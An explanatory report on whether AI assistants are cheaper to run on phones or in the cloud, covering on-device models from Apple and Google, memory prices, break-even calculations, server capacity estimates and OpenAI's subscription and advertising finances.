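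Apple uses the larger model mainly for speech, to produce Siri's more expressive voices and to turn dictation into punctuated text without the speaker's stumbles. The new voice, which uses only a billion active parameters, scored 4.15 out of 5 with human listeners, compared with 3.87 for the old one. Judges preferred the new dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the old system 17.6 percent. For general text, graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6 percent of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3 percent. Apple ran these tests itself against its own older software, so they show progress but not how the models compare with other companies'.

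### What Google ships

Google (2026) said in April that Gemini Nano, its on-device model for Android, was available on more than 140 million devices. Google had counted three billion active Android devices in 2021, so fewer than one in twenty could run it.

The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on two open models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which work like models of two and four billion parameters. According to Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), they take up 4.2 and 5.9 gigabytes and suit phones with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Oliveira's files for the same models were smaller, at 2.6 and 3.7 gigabytes, presumably because they stored the parameters less precisely. Google says the new Nano is up to four times faster than the previous version and uses up to 60 percent less battery.

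Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported in late August that Google listed only seven phones with the model, the four Pixel 11 phones and Samsung's three newest foldables. The features tied to new hardware include Rambler, which cleans up rambling voice typing, and Create My Widget, which builds a small home-screen panel from a description. Only the Pixel 11 phones had either feature, even though Samsung's foldables have the same model. According to 9to5Google, the wider set of features that Google calls Gemini Intelligence requires 12 gigabytes of memory, a flagship chip and Nano version 3 or later.

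| On-device model | Parameters | Memory in the device | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 8 GB | iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 16 and later; iPads and Macs from M1 |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion in flash, 1–4 billion in use | 12 GB | iPhone Air and 17 Pro; iPads from M4 and Macs from M3 |
| Google Gemini Nano 4 | about 2 or 4 billion | 12 GB | seven phones in August 2026 |

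### Why a cheap speaker can run none of them

Small smart speakers have generally shipped with about a gigabyte of memory or less, which is too little for the 3-billion-parameter model even with no other software loaded. Even the 600-million-parameter model in Oliveira's game, a 614-megabyte file, needs a phone with at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

Some of the other limits matter less for a speaker. It runs on wall power, and it only has to generate about four tokens a second to keep up with its own speech. But it would still have to read the request and the assistant's standing instructions before answering. A chip a tenth as fast as the Pixel 7 Pro's would take 25 to 50 seconds to read 1,000 tokens, which is too long to wait for the answer to a simple question. A manufacturer could build a speaker with a phone's chip and memory, but it would no longer be cheap.

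Apple's June list of devices that support Siri AI doesn't include the HomePod, its smart speaker. It includes the Apple Watch only when a supported iPhone is nearby, presumably because the phone does the computing. The Next Web reported in July that the Apple TV box then on sale couldn't run any Apple Intelligence features, and that its replacement would need a chip like the one in the iPhone 15 Pro. The new box arrived in October with a newer phone chip, the A19, according to MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Smart Home Lineup* (2026). On the same day, Apple announced HomeView, a home hub with a seven-inch screen and Siri AI. A device can offer Siri AI without running a model itself, as the Watch seems to, so a cheap speaker could too if a phone or server did the computing.

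### Putting a small model into a game

A model that fits on a phone may still be unable to do the job. Oliveira, a software engineer, spent five days in April 2026 building Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android in Portuguese, English and Spanish. Phones with enough memory ran Gemma 4 E2B and the rest ran Qwen3 0.6B. He first asked the model to do everything: pick a word of the right length, give it a category and a difficulty rating, and write five hints, all in a strict format the game could read. He describes five kinds of failure.

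- **Format.** The model added stray formatting to its answer or translated the labels into Portuguese or Spanish, so the game couldn't find the word.
- **Rules.** In 30 to 50 percent of early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Sometimes it was in the wrong language, or a hint contained the word itself.
- **Long sessions.** After about three puzzles in a row with Qwen, and five to seven with Gemma, the hints became repetitive.
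- **Waiting.** Players had to wait one to three minutes for their first seven puzzles, partly because each usable puzzle took 2.5 attempts on average.
- **Differences between models.** Instructions that suited one model could make another worse, so every extra model needed its own tuning. Oliveira considered seven models, tried three and kept two.

He rewrote the instructions four times. Writing "Brazilian Portuguese" instead of the code "pt" helped, as did including an example of a word the game would reject. The share of words with the wrong length fell to between 10 and 15 percent, which was still too high for a game.

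Oliveira therefore gave the model less to do, and concluded that the most reliable on-device feature is "one where the LLM does the least". If each field has an 85 percent chance of being right, all seven fields are right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for two fields. In the final design, the word comes from a list that people have checked, and the model writes three short hints about it, which takes a second or two. The game tries several ways of reading the model's answer, and if they all fail, it shows fixed hints, such as the number of letters.

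This is one developer's experience with one game, and his failure rates are rough counts from development. Better tools could also prevent some of the failures. Software can restrict a model to tokens that keep its answer in the right format, though this doesn't help it count letters. Still, Apple uses its larger model in a similar way, to clean up dictation and read text aloud. These are narrow jobs in which the user supplies the content and a small mistake does little harm.

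Wang and colleagues' tests also show that the best model size depends on the task. On easy science questions, a 70-million-parameter model was about a third less accurate than a 1.4-billion-parameter model but generated text more than ten times as fast. On multi-step mathematics problems, the small models were fast but almost always wrong, and the larger ones were too slow to be practical.

### How far behind the frontier

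Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the scores of open models running on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind those of the best models anywhere. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on one general index of ability, slightly above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Better models were already available by then, and GPT-5 scored 69 a week later.

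The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for well-known tests. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, the best open models of any size were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, but many of those open models need a server.

A phone lags further because it has much less memory, bandwidth and power. The RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second and draws up to 575 watts. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits on the card and can write at most 120 tokens a second. It doesn't fit on a 12-gigabyte phone, and if it did, it could write only four tokens a second. Developers need time to work out how to fit the same ability into a model about a tenth of the size, which a phone could run.

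The investor Tunguz estimated in April 2026 that the ability of GPT-4o took three to four months to reach a laptop and 23 months to reach a phone, in the form of Gemma 4 E4B. He based this on only one test, of short programming exercises. A four-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4o on such exercises and still store far fewer facts.

His 23 months also end when only the best phones have the ability. E4B suits phones with 12 gigabytes of memory, and most people's phones have less. Someone who buys a mid-range phone and keeps it for four years could wait several more years for an ability the newest Pixel already has.

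## Is running the model on the device cheaper once everything is counted?

People often describe on-device inference as free because nobody is billed for each answer. Oliveira writes that it "removes per-query cost". Vinjam and Narukulla propose moving most inference off servers, partly because the hardware "already exists" in people's devices. Running the model on a phone does lower the server bill, but somebody has paid for the phone's memory, and the owner gives up some battery life. The company also has to deliver the model and keep it working on many kinds of phone.

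### The costs that don't appear on a bill

The electricity a phone uses to write an answer costs almost nothing. *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb of 0.1 joules per token for every billion parameters. By that rule, a phone with a 3-billion-parameter model uses 0.04 watt-hours to write the example answer, close to the earlier estimate of 0.056. At 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, either figure comes to less than a thousandth of a cent.

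Battery wear can cost more. Suppose a replacement battery costs $100 and lasts 1,000 full charges, so each charge costs 10 cents in wear. An answer that uses 0.4 percent of a charge costs $0.0004, about twice what DeepSeek spent on the example answer. Owners who replace the phone before the battery wears out don't pay for a new battery.

The company pays for downloads. If delivery costs a cent per gigabyte, sending the larger model in Oliveira's game to one phone costs 2.6 cents, as much as about 120 cloud answers. Each new version costs the same again unless the company sends only the changes.

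A developer also pays engineers to make the model work on different chips. About 90 of the 204 code changes in Oliveira's project concerned AI, although the model wrote only three short hints in the end. He rejected one tool for running models partly because of a documented fault on Adreno graphics chips, common in Android phones, that could freeze the screen for 20 to 50 seconds. Google's built-in service avoids much of this work but runs only on selected phones. *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta search for model designs by timing them on real hardware, to find ones that respond quickly on as many devices as possible. A company with 100 million users can spread the cost of this work over far more people than a small developer can.

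### The price of four more gigabytes

Memory is the largest cost. The larger on-device models from Apple and Google need a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory, and a typical mid-range phone has 8.

Phone memory cost about $10 a gigabyte in early 2026, after tripling in about a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Wccftech's *Mobile DRAM prices expected to increase*. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), from the market researcher TrendForce, estimated that contract prices for LPDDR5X, a fast type of phone memory, would rise 78 to 83 percent in the second quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected another 8 to 13 percent for the third quarter. Together these increases would bring the price to about $20 a gigabyte. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' figures, but Wccftech also reported long-term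 contracts at up to $21.

Four extra gigabytes of memory therefore cost a phone maker about $40 at the start of the year and $80 by the autumn. These figures exclude any faster processor or extra storage. To keep a 40 percent gross margin at the autumn cost, the maker would have to add $133 to the price of the phone.

The shortage is mainly due to memory makers moving production toward data-center chips, and it has sharply raised phone makers' costs. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimates that components for a low-end phone cost 70 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than those for a similar phone a year earlier, with increases of 52 percent for mid-range phones and nearly 50 percent for high-end ones. Memory made up 59 percent of component costs in phones under $400 in the first quarter, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Thanks,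 AI companies* (Rao, 2026).

Phone makers have both raised prices and cut specifications:

- **Prices.** IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts an average phone price of $581 this year, up 27.6 percent. IDC's December forecast for 2027 is $682, as Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports. Samsung reportedly plans to add $20 to $60 to eight Galaxy A models in January, according to Thesis9's *Why Are Phones Getting More Expensive?* (2026), though it hasn't confirmed this.
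- **Memory.** TrendForce found that 16-gigabyte phones were becoming rarer, mid-range phones were returning to 8 gigabytes, and most entry-level phones had about 4. It still expected the average phone's memory to grow 10 percent, to 8.5 gigabytes, partly because makers were producing fewer phones with very little.

TrendForce adds that phone brands are relying more on cloud services to save memory. Data centers' demand for memory is therefore pushing some work from phones back to data centers.

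### How many answers pay for the memory

The extra memory pays for itself when the cloud answers it replaces would have cost as much:

answers needed = extra hardware cost ÷ cloud cost per answer

If an answer costs $0.0002 in the cloud, roughly DeepSeek's cost for the example answer, the phone has to produce 200,000 answers to break even on $40 of memory, or 137 a day over four years. At the autumn price of $80, it has to produce 400,000, or 274 a day.

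| Cloud request | Cost per request | Requests a day to cover $40 | Requests a day to cover $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answer, DeepSeek's cost | $0.0002 | 137 | 274 |
| Example answer, with four times the chip cost | $0.0008 | 34 | 68 |
| Example answer, at Flash-Lite's list price | $0.0016 | 17 | 34 |
| Task of many steps | $0.02 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The second row uses the high end of Kobrosly's estimate of full serving costs. The third applies to an app developer. When the model runs on the phone, the developer saves the price of a cloud answer rather than the provider's cost of producing it.

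Running the model on the phone would save the provider about $1.46 over four years if the user asks five questions a day, but the memory it needs costs $80. Saving $80 in that time would take about 274 questions a day, which would keep the phone generating answers for about three hours and use a full battery charge every day.

The first row probably makes the phone look better than it should. It compares a 3-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek's far larger one, and a provider could run the small model on a server for much less. Cloud costs are also likely to fall during the phone's life, while the buyer pays for the memory upfront. If the cost of simple answers fell by a factor of 1.7 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the easiest range of science questions, the phone would need to produce about 510 answers a day to cover $80.

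### Where local running would pay

Running the model on the device looks much more economical for long tasks. The 30-step weekend planner, for example, costs about $0.02. If the phone did three such tasks a day, the savings would cover the cost of the memory in under four years.

Running the model on the phone would save the most money on the requests that small models handle worst. Phones can't yet do this work reliably, and they are slow at it. The tasks they do well, such as cleaning up dictation or summarizing a message, cost a fraction of a cent each in the cloud.

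One good reply is that memory has other uses, such as keeping more apps open and helping with photos and games, so only part of its cost should be charged to the assistant. If the assistant accounts for a quarter of the $80, the break-even for short answers falls to 68 a day. If the buyer would have chosen a 12-gigabyte phone anyway, the extra hardware cost is zero. This argument is strong for expensive phones, where TrendForce says 12 gigabytes is becoming standard, but weaker for cheaper ones. Counterpoint found that most of the memory upgrades in 2025 were in premium phones, because existing capacities already met performance needs in most price ranges, according to MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026). In a mid-range phone, then, more of the extra memory would be there for AI.

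Running the model on the device can save the phone maker money even when the total cost goes up. Suppose a company sells 100 million phones with the extra memory the model needs, and each owner asks five questions a day. Answering them in the cloud would cost the company about $146 million over four years. The memory costs $8 billion, but if the company can add that to the price of the phones, the buyers pay for it and the company saves the $146 million. IDC notes that consumers are paying directly for the memory that on-device AI needs. The company gains only if the higher price doesn't drive away too many buyers.

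A company that sells cloud computing has the opposite incentive. Vinjam and Narukulla suggest that inference has stayed in data centers partly because cloud companies can charge for every token there but earn nothing from answers generated on the user's own device.

### Thousands of idle chips or one busy one

Short answers cost more to produce on the phone than in the cloud because the phone's chip is idle almost all day. Five answers a day at 40 seconds each use it for just over three minutes. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, one H800 can produce about 230,000 example answers a day, enough for 46,000 people asking five questions each. Renting that chip for four years at $2 an hour costs about $70,000. Giving each of those people four more gigabytes of phone memory costs $3.7 million.

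Sharing also affects whether larger machines are cheaper than the cloud. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of running a programming agent at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. One developer used Claude Opus through Anthropic's cloud service for 28 days, then an open-weight model, GLM, on four of the company's own Nvidia chips for another 28. Counting hardware, running costs and labor, the company's own chips were 40.1 percent cheaper than the cloud if other teams shared them, but 43.8 percent more expensive if the company reserved them for this work. GLM's work also needed more repairs, with fixes making up 74.9 percent of the code changes, compared with 45.9 percent with Claude. The study covered only one developer, whose tasks differed between the two periods, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other companies.

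Vinjam and Narukulla argue that local devices also use less energy, but their calculation overstates the server's energy use 32-fold. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a request the same size as the example answer, they assume 32 users share an H100. Each user's share of its power is 21 watts and the answer takes 17.6 seconds, which comes to 0.10 watt-hours. (They print milliwatt-hours, but the figures work out to watt-hours.) They then multiply by 32 users, although they have already divided the power among them, and get 3.3 watt-hours. This makes the server appear to use about six times as much energy as a high-end laptop, which uses 0.52 watt-hours.

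Without the extra multiplication, the laptop uses five times as much energy as the server. For a billion people asking 30 questions a day, Vinjam and Narukulla claim that local inference would save 19 terawatt-hours a year. After the correction, the servers would use 1.1 terawatt-hours a year and the laptops 5.7. Cooling, idle machines and ordinary processors add to the servers' total, but even at the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for each Gemini prompt, the servers would use only 2.6 terawatt-hours.

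### Would the cloud need 100 million GPUs?

A widely repeated argument for on-device models is that the cloud could never serve everyone. Liu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take around 100 million H100 chips, and Wang and colleagues repeated the figure in 2025. It comes from this formula:

GPUs = people × share of the day × operations per token × tokens per second ÷ operations per second per chip

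Liu and colleagues assumed that all 7.88 billion people would use a model for 5 percent of the day, at 50 tokens a second. They also assumed that GPT-4 needs 220 billion operations per token and that an H100 performs 60 trillion a second. That works out to 72 million chips, which they rounded up to 100 million.

Dividing 60 trillion operations a second per chip by the 11 trillion that each user needs gives only 5.5 users per chip. That is far too few, because 60 trillion is roughly the H100's speed for 32-bit arithmetic, and language models normally run at 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the chip's specialized units can perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second. Liu and colleagues also counted one operation per parameter, when the usual figure is two. With both corrections, a chip could serve about 45 users, and the number of chips needed falls to about 9 million.

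Benchmark speeds lead to a similar number. Liu and colleagues assume a demand of 19.7 billion output tokens a second. At the speed LMSYS measured for DeepSeek's model, generating them would take 7 million H100s, plus more to read the input. By Epoch AI's estimate for short requests, the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle already meet this demand.

That demand is 216,000 output tokens per person per day, or about 150,000 words, which is more than anyone could read in the 72 minutes allowed. But agents write many tokens that nobody reads, and three of the 30-step tasks with reasoning would use about as many.

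Vinjam and Narukulla, who also favor local inference, estimate that a billion users would need only 35,000 H100s. Three assumptions explain the difference:

| | Liu and colleagues | Vinjam and Narukulla | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.88 billion | 1 billion | 8 |
| Output tokens per person per day | 216,000 | 15,000 | 14 |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 273 | 4,960 | 18 |
| Chips needed, before rounding | 72 million | 35,000 | 2,060 |

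Vinjam and Narukulla's estimate of 35,000 chips is too low. LMSYS measured about 2,800 output tokens a second per H100, with other chips reading the input. At those speeds, a billion people asking 30 questions a day would need about 115,000 chips, and perhaps twice that for the busiest hours. The estimate is also inconsistent with their own energy figures. 35,000 chips drawing 700 watts all year would use 0.2 terawatt-hours, about a hundredth of the 21.9 terawatt-hours they give for the same billion users.

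### Splitting one answer between phone and server

A phone and a server can also share the work on a single answer, as in the Huawei system that Jin and colleagues built. The phone shows the server's opening tokens just slowly enough to cover the time it needs to take over:

display time per token = phone's time per token + (phone's reading time − wait for the server's first token) ÷ opening tokens after the first

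Suppose the phone needs 2.5 seconds to read the input and 40 milliseconds to write each token, and the server's first token arrives after half a second. If the server sends 20 more tokens, the phone can show one every 140 milliseconds until its own are ready, which is about as fast as people read. If the server sends only two more, the phone would have to show one a second, and the user would notice the delay.

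Shortening the input for the phone takes the server little extra work. The server already calculates how much each part matters as it reads the input, so it picks the most important sentences and sends the phone a compressed list of them, a few hundred bytes long. Cutting the input by 40 percent reduced quality by at most several percent. If the server runs a larger model, the phone can also use the server's opening tokens to correct its own.

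Splitting an answer would cut the bill much less than the 15-fold gain in requests per server suggests, and it is better for shortening the wait than for saving money. At DeepSeek's costs, reading the example answer's input on the server still costs $0.00006, and 20 output tokens add $0.000006, for a saving of about 69 percent. With an 8,000-token input, the saving is only 23 percent, because the server still reads all of the input. The phone also needs enough memory to hold its model, so the $80 cost remains.

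Another design uses speculative decoding, with the phone guessing several tokens and the server checking them. Jin and colleagues show why this is difficult over a mobile network. If the user should see a token every 35 milliseconds and the server accepts three of the five guesses in each round, a round has to finish in 105 milliseconds. The phone takes 40 milliseconds to guess and the server takes 30 to check. That leaves 35 milliseconds for the data to travel both ways, which mobile networks often can't manage, and the phone has to repeat the exchange throughout the answer.

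### Privacy, offline use and speed

Some people would want an on-device model even if it cost more, because their text would never have to leave the phone. Wang and colleagues point out that many companies and government agencies restrict the use of cloud models for sensitive data, and that strict legal rules apply to health information. If that privacy is worth $20 a year to a buyer, it makes up for the $80 of memory in four years, however few questions they ask. The benefit shrinks if the phone sends its harder requests to a server, since those may be the most personal ones. Jin and colleagues have the phone remove names and phone numbers before sending a request, but the rest of the message can still identify someone.

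On-device models also work without a connection. This is useful for translating a menu abroad or dictating a note on a plane, but it doesn't help with the weather or train times, which the phone has to fetch online.

Local models are faster only for short requests. Vinjam and Narukulla put the delay at 20 to 100 milliseconds on a local device and 100 to 800 milliseconds in the cloud, where most of the delay is network time. A phone could therefore start on a short command sooner, but a server is much faster with a long email thread because a phone processes the input so slowly.

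These reasons are strongest for small, frequent jobs on personal text, such as dictation, message summaries and suggested replies. Moving these jobs to the device would save the cloud provider little money, but a small model can do them, and people may prefer to keep them private.

### How long until most phones can do it

Vinjam and Narukulla are right that the hardware already exists for anyone who owns a capable phone, and using a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little. But few people own such a phone. In April 2026, fewer than one in twenty Android devices could run Gemini Nano.

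Suppose Android makers sell 700 million phones a year, somewhat fewer than IDC's August forecast implies for 2026. If a quarter of them can run Nano, half of Android's installed base of about three billion will be able to run it in about eight years. If half can, it will take about four. Both estimates assume that nobody discards a capable phone in the meantime.

Phone sales are also falling. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22 percent lower than a year earlier, a record drop, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) expects no recovery before 2028. IDC's December forecast for 2027 is 953 million phones, which Gangwar describes as the lowest total since 2012. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 1Q26* suggests that people may permanently switch to keeping their phones longer. It also mentions cloud phones, which do much of their computing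 on a server, as an option for models with little memory.

Most of the expected drop in phone shipments is in cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Going by IDC's totals, shipments of more expensive phones will rise only slightly, from about 735 million to 773 million, and some of those will be the same models at higher prices. The average new phone will therefore have more memory, but mainly because fewer people will buy cheap ones.

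People who do buy cheap phones may not get more capable chips either. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs to Mitigate DRAM Crisis* reports that phone makers are returning to older budget processors to limit price rises. For owners of these phones, and for anyone who keeps an old phone because a new one costs too much, the assistant will have to run on a server for years.

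## Can subscriptions, advertising and bundles pay for free use?

Many people whose assistant has to run on a server won't pay for it, so someone else has to cover their costs. OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether that can work, because its accounts have leaked. It has about 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing and no large older business to draw on.

### The accounts for 2025

The table comes from Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (June 2026). Zitron's newsletter is harshly critical of the AI industry, but the figures are from OpenAI's audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them.

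| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's widely reported loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 includes a very large accounting charge from its conversion into a for-profit company. That charge has nothing to do with the cost of answering questions, so the operating loss is a better guide. Research and development alone cost $6 billion more than OpenAI took in, and the company would have lost over $13 billion even if serving its customers had cost nothing.

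### Why the margin is 70, 33 or 43 percent

Reports about the same year give very different margins, mainly because they treat free users differently.

| Measure | Costs it subtracts from revenue | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | Running models for paying users | about 70% in October |
| Adjusted gross margin | Running models for all users | 33% |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts | Everything booked as cost of revenue | 43% |

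OpenAI's compute margin rose from about 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent in October 2025, according to internal figures that The Information obtained from a person with knowledge of the company's finances. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise to lower prices for rented computing power, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier.

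OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, however, fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, against a target of 46 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations, so it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, cites a report that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. Subtracting only the cost of paying users from revenue of $13.1 billion gives a margin of 66 percent, which fits a compute margin that rose from 52 to 70 percent during the year. Subtracting the cost of free users as well gives 35 percent, close to the reported margin of 33 percent. Free use therefore took about 31 cents of every dollar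 OpenAI earned.

It is harder to tell where the audited accounts record the cost of serving free users. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, but Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts inference alone at $8.4 billion. If both figures are right, at least $0.9 billion of inference is recorded on another line. The amount is probably larger, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, or $2.6 billion, and Sevilla and colleagues note that this would normally count as a cost of revenue. That share and the $4.5 billion for paying users add up to $7.1 billion, which is almost all of the reported cost of revenue.

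Most of the $4 billion cost of free users would then be in sales and marketing, which grew fivefold in a year. Sevilla and colleagues suspected this before the accounts leaked, since the free version is OpenAI's main way of advertising itself. The split of Microsoft's charges is evidence against this. OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of them under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing, so if free users are a marketing expense, OpenAI must have served most of them on other companies' servers. The published accounts don't show which line includes most of the cost. Either way, moving it from one line to the other changes the gross margin but not the operating loss.

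### What a free user costs

ChatGPT may have averaged 700 million free users in 2025, a guess based on its growth from over 500 million weekly users to about 900 million. The $4 billion would then come to about $5.70 per free user. Even if free users had sent all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, each prompt would have cost about 0.44 cents.

That is about 20 times what DeepSeek spent on the example answer. Part of the gap is overhead that a chip calculation leaves out. ChatGPT may also run larger models than DeepSeek's, and its free users can upload files, search the web and make pictures, which all cost more than a short text reply. The estimate is rough, but it is based on a company's actual spending, so it is a useful check on figures from benchmarks.

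Paying customers covered the cost of free use in 2025. After the cost of inference for all users, free and paid, OpenAI had about $4.6 billion of its revenue left, or $2 billion after Microsoft's share. If free use had cost nothing, the operating loss would still have been about $17 billion.

### Three quarters of 2026

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
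|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $6.95 billion | 122% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 150% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 109% |

The first row is from Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, and the others are from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The "adjusted" figures leave out some costs, which in the third quarter included $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including the share pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

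Greg Brockman said in early November that more than half of the revenue now comes from businesses. Price cuts, new models and demand for agents drove the jump in the third quarter.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its annualized run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to twelve months. OpenAI won't say how it calculates its run rate, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use, so part of it is a forecast.

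The $50 billion annual pace is consistent with the other figures. One quarter at that pace brings in $12.5 billion. That and the $22.4 billion from the first three quarters add up to $34.9 billion, almost exactly the $35 billion OpenAI has projected for the year.

### Why a flat fee needs limits

Most consumer subscriptions charge the same price however much a person uses the service. This works for streaming because delivering one more film costs almost nothing. Each answer from an assistant costs money, so subscribers who ask little subsidize those who ask a lot.

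In an invented example, 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month. Of these, 80 use $2 of computing each, 15 use $10 each and five use $100 each. Online services typically have a few very heavy users.

| | Revenue | Computing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2,000 | $810 | $1,190 |
| The five heaviest users double their use | $2,000 | $1,310 | $690 |
| Price rises to $25 and half the light users cancel | $1,500 | $730 | $770 |
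| A usage limit holds the heaviest users to $40 each | $2,000 | $510 | $1,490 |
| Two of the heaviest users move to a $200 plan | $2,360 | $810 | $1,550 |

Five people initially account for 62 percent of the computing. Raising the price for everyone makes things worse, because the people who leave get the least from the service and cost the least to serve. A usage limit or a more expensive plan affects only the heavy users. But an expensive plan can still lose money because the people who buy it intend to use it heavily, as OpenAI found with its $200 plan.

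Agents make the problem much larger. At GPT-6 Sol's list price of 0.7 cents for the example answer, a person would have to ask about 95 questions a day to use up a $20 monthly fee. A 30-step agent task costs roughly 31 cents on Sol with caching, so about two a day would use up the fee, and an agent can work while its user is asleep.

That is why providers cap messages and give people who pay less a cheaper model. Apple ties limits to its iCloud+ storage plans. Some flat fees for business customers are disappearing. In December, OpenAI offered California government agencies its enterprise product with no monthly fee per user and half off usage prices, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Charging by use stops light users from subsidizing heavy ones, but consumers tend to dislike bills they can't predict.

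### How many free users one subscriber can carry

By Zitron's count, about 2.6 percent of ChatGPT's users paid in February 2025. By the end of March 2026, 55 million of 905 million users paid, or 6 percent, and in early December over 100 million of 1.2 billion did, or about 8 percent. Some of the growth came from Go, a cheap plan with advertising. In October 2025 OpenAI also gave people in India a year of Go for free, and Zitron couldn't establish whether the count includes them.

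There are now about 11 free users for each paying one. The last column of the table shows how many free users a subscription could support if OpenAI kept 70 percent of the fee after paying for the subscriber's own computing and each free user cost $5.70 a year.

| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price | Free users it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Go, in cheaper countries | $5 | 7 |
| Go, elsewhere | $8 | 12 |
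| Plus | $20 | 29 |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | depends heavily on use |

If every subscriber were on the $8 plan, their fees would just about cover the cost of the free users, and with many Plus subscribers the fees would cover it easily. If a fifth of the fee also went to Microsoft, as in 2025, each $8 subscription would cover only eight free users. App-store commissions and payment fees would lower that number further.

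The 70 percent is an average across companies, developers and consumers, and nobody has published a margin for each plan. A Go subscriber in a country with low prices could plausibly cost more than $1.50 a month to serve. The plan may still make sense for OpenAI, since the same person would also cost money to serve on the free version and would pay nothing.

### Advertising at $3 per user

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the advertising business had a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30.

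Spread over all 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion is $2.50 a year each, or about $2.70 for each of the 1.1 billion who don't pay. At the price of $25 per thousand views that Rijo uses, each ad view earns 2.5 cents. The table shows what these sums cover at the costs calculated earlier.

| Request | Cost | Requests one ad view covers | Requests $2.70 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answer at DeepSeek's cost | $0.00021 | 119 | 35 a day |
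| The same, with 2,000 reasoning tokens | $0.0008 | 31 | 9 a day |
| Average free ChatGPT prompt in 2025, roughly | $0.0044 | 6 | 1.7 a day |
| 30-step agent task with caching | $0.013 | 2 | 4 a week |
| The same, with reasoning at each step | $0.031 | less than 1 | 1.7 a week |

Advertising works well as a way to pay for short answers. Morgan Stanley estimated that a Google search cost about a fifth of a cent in 2022, according to Rijo, and search advertising has covered that cost for decades. The example answer costs a tenth as much. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in early 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He called this "a couple year problem at worst", and he was right about short replies from efficient models.

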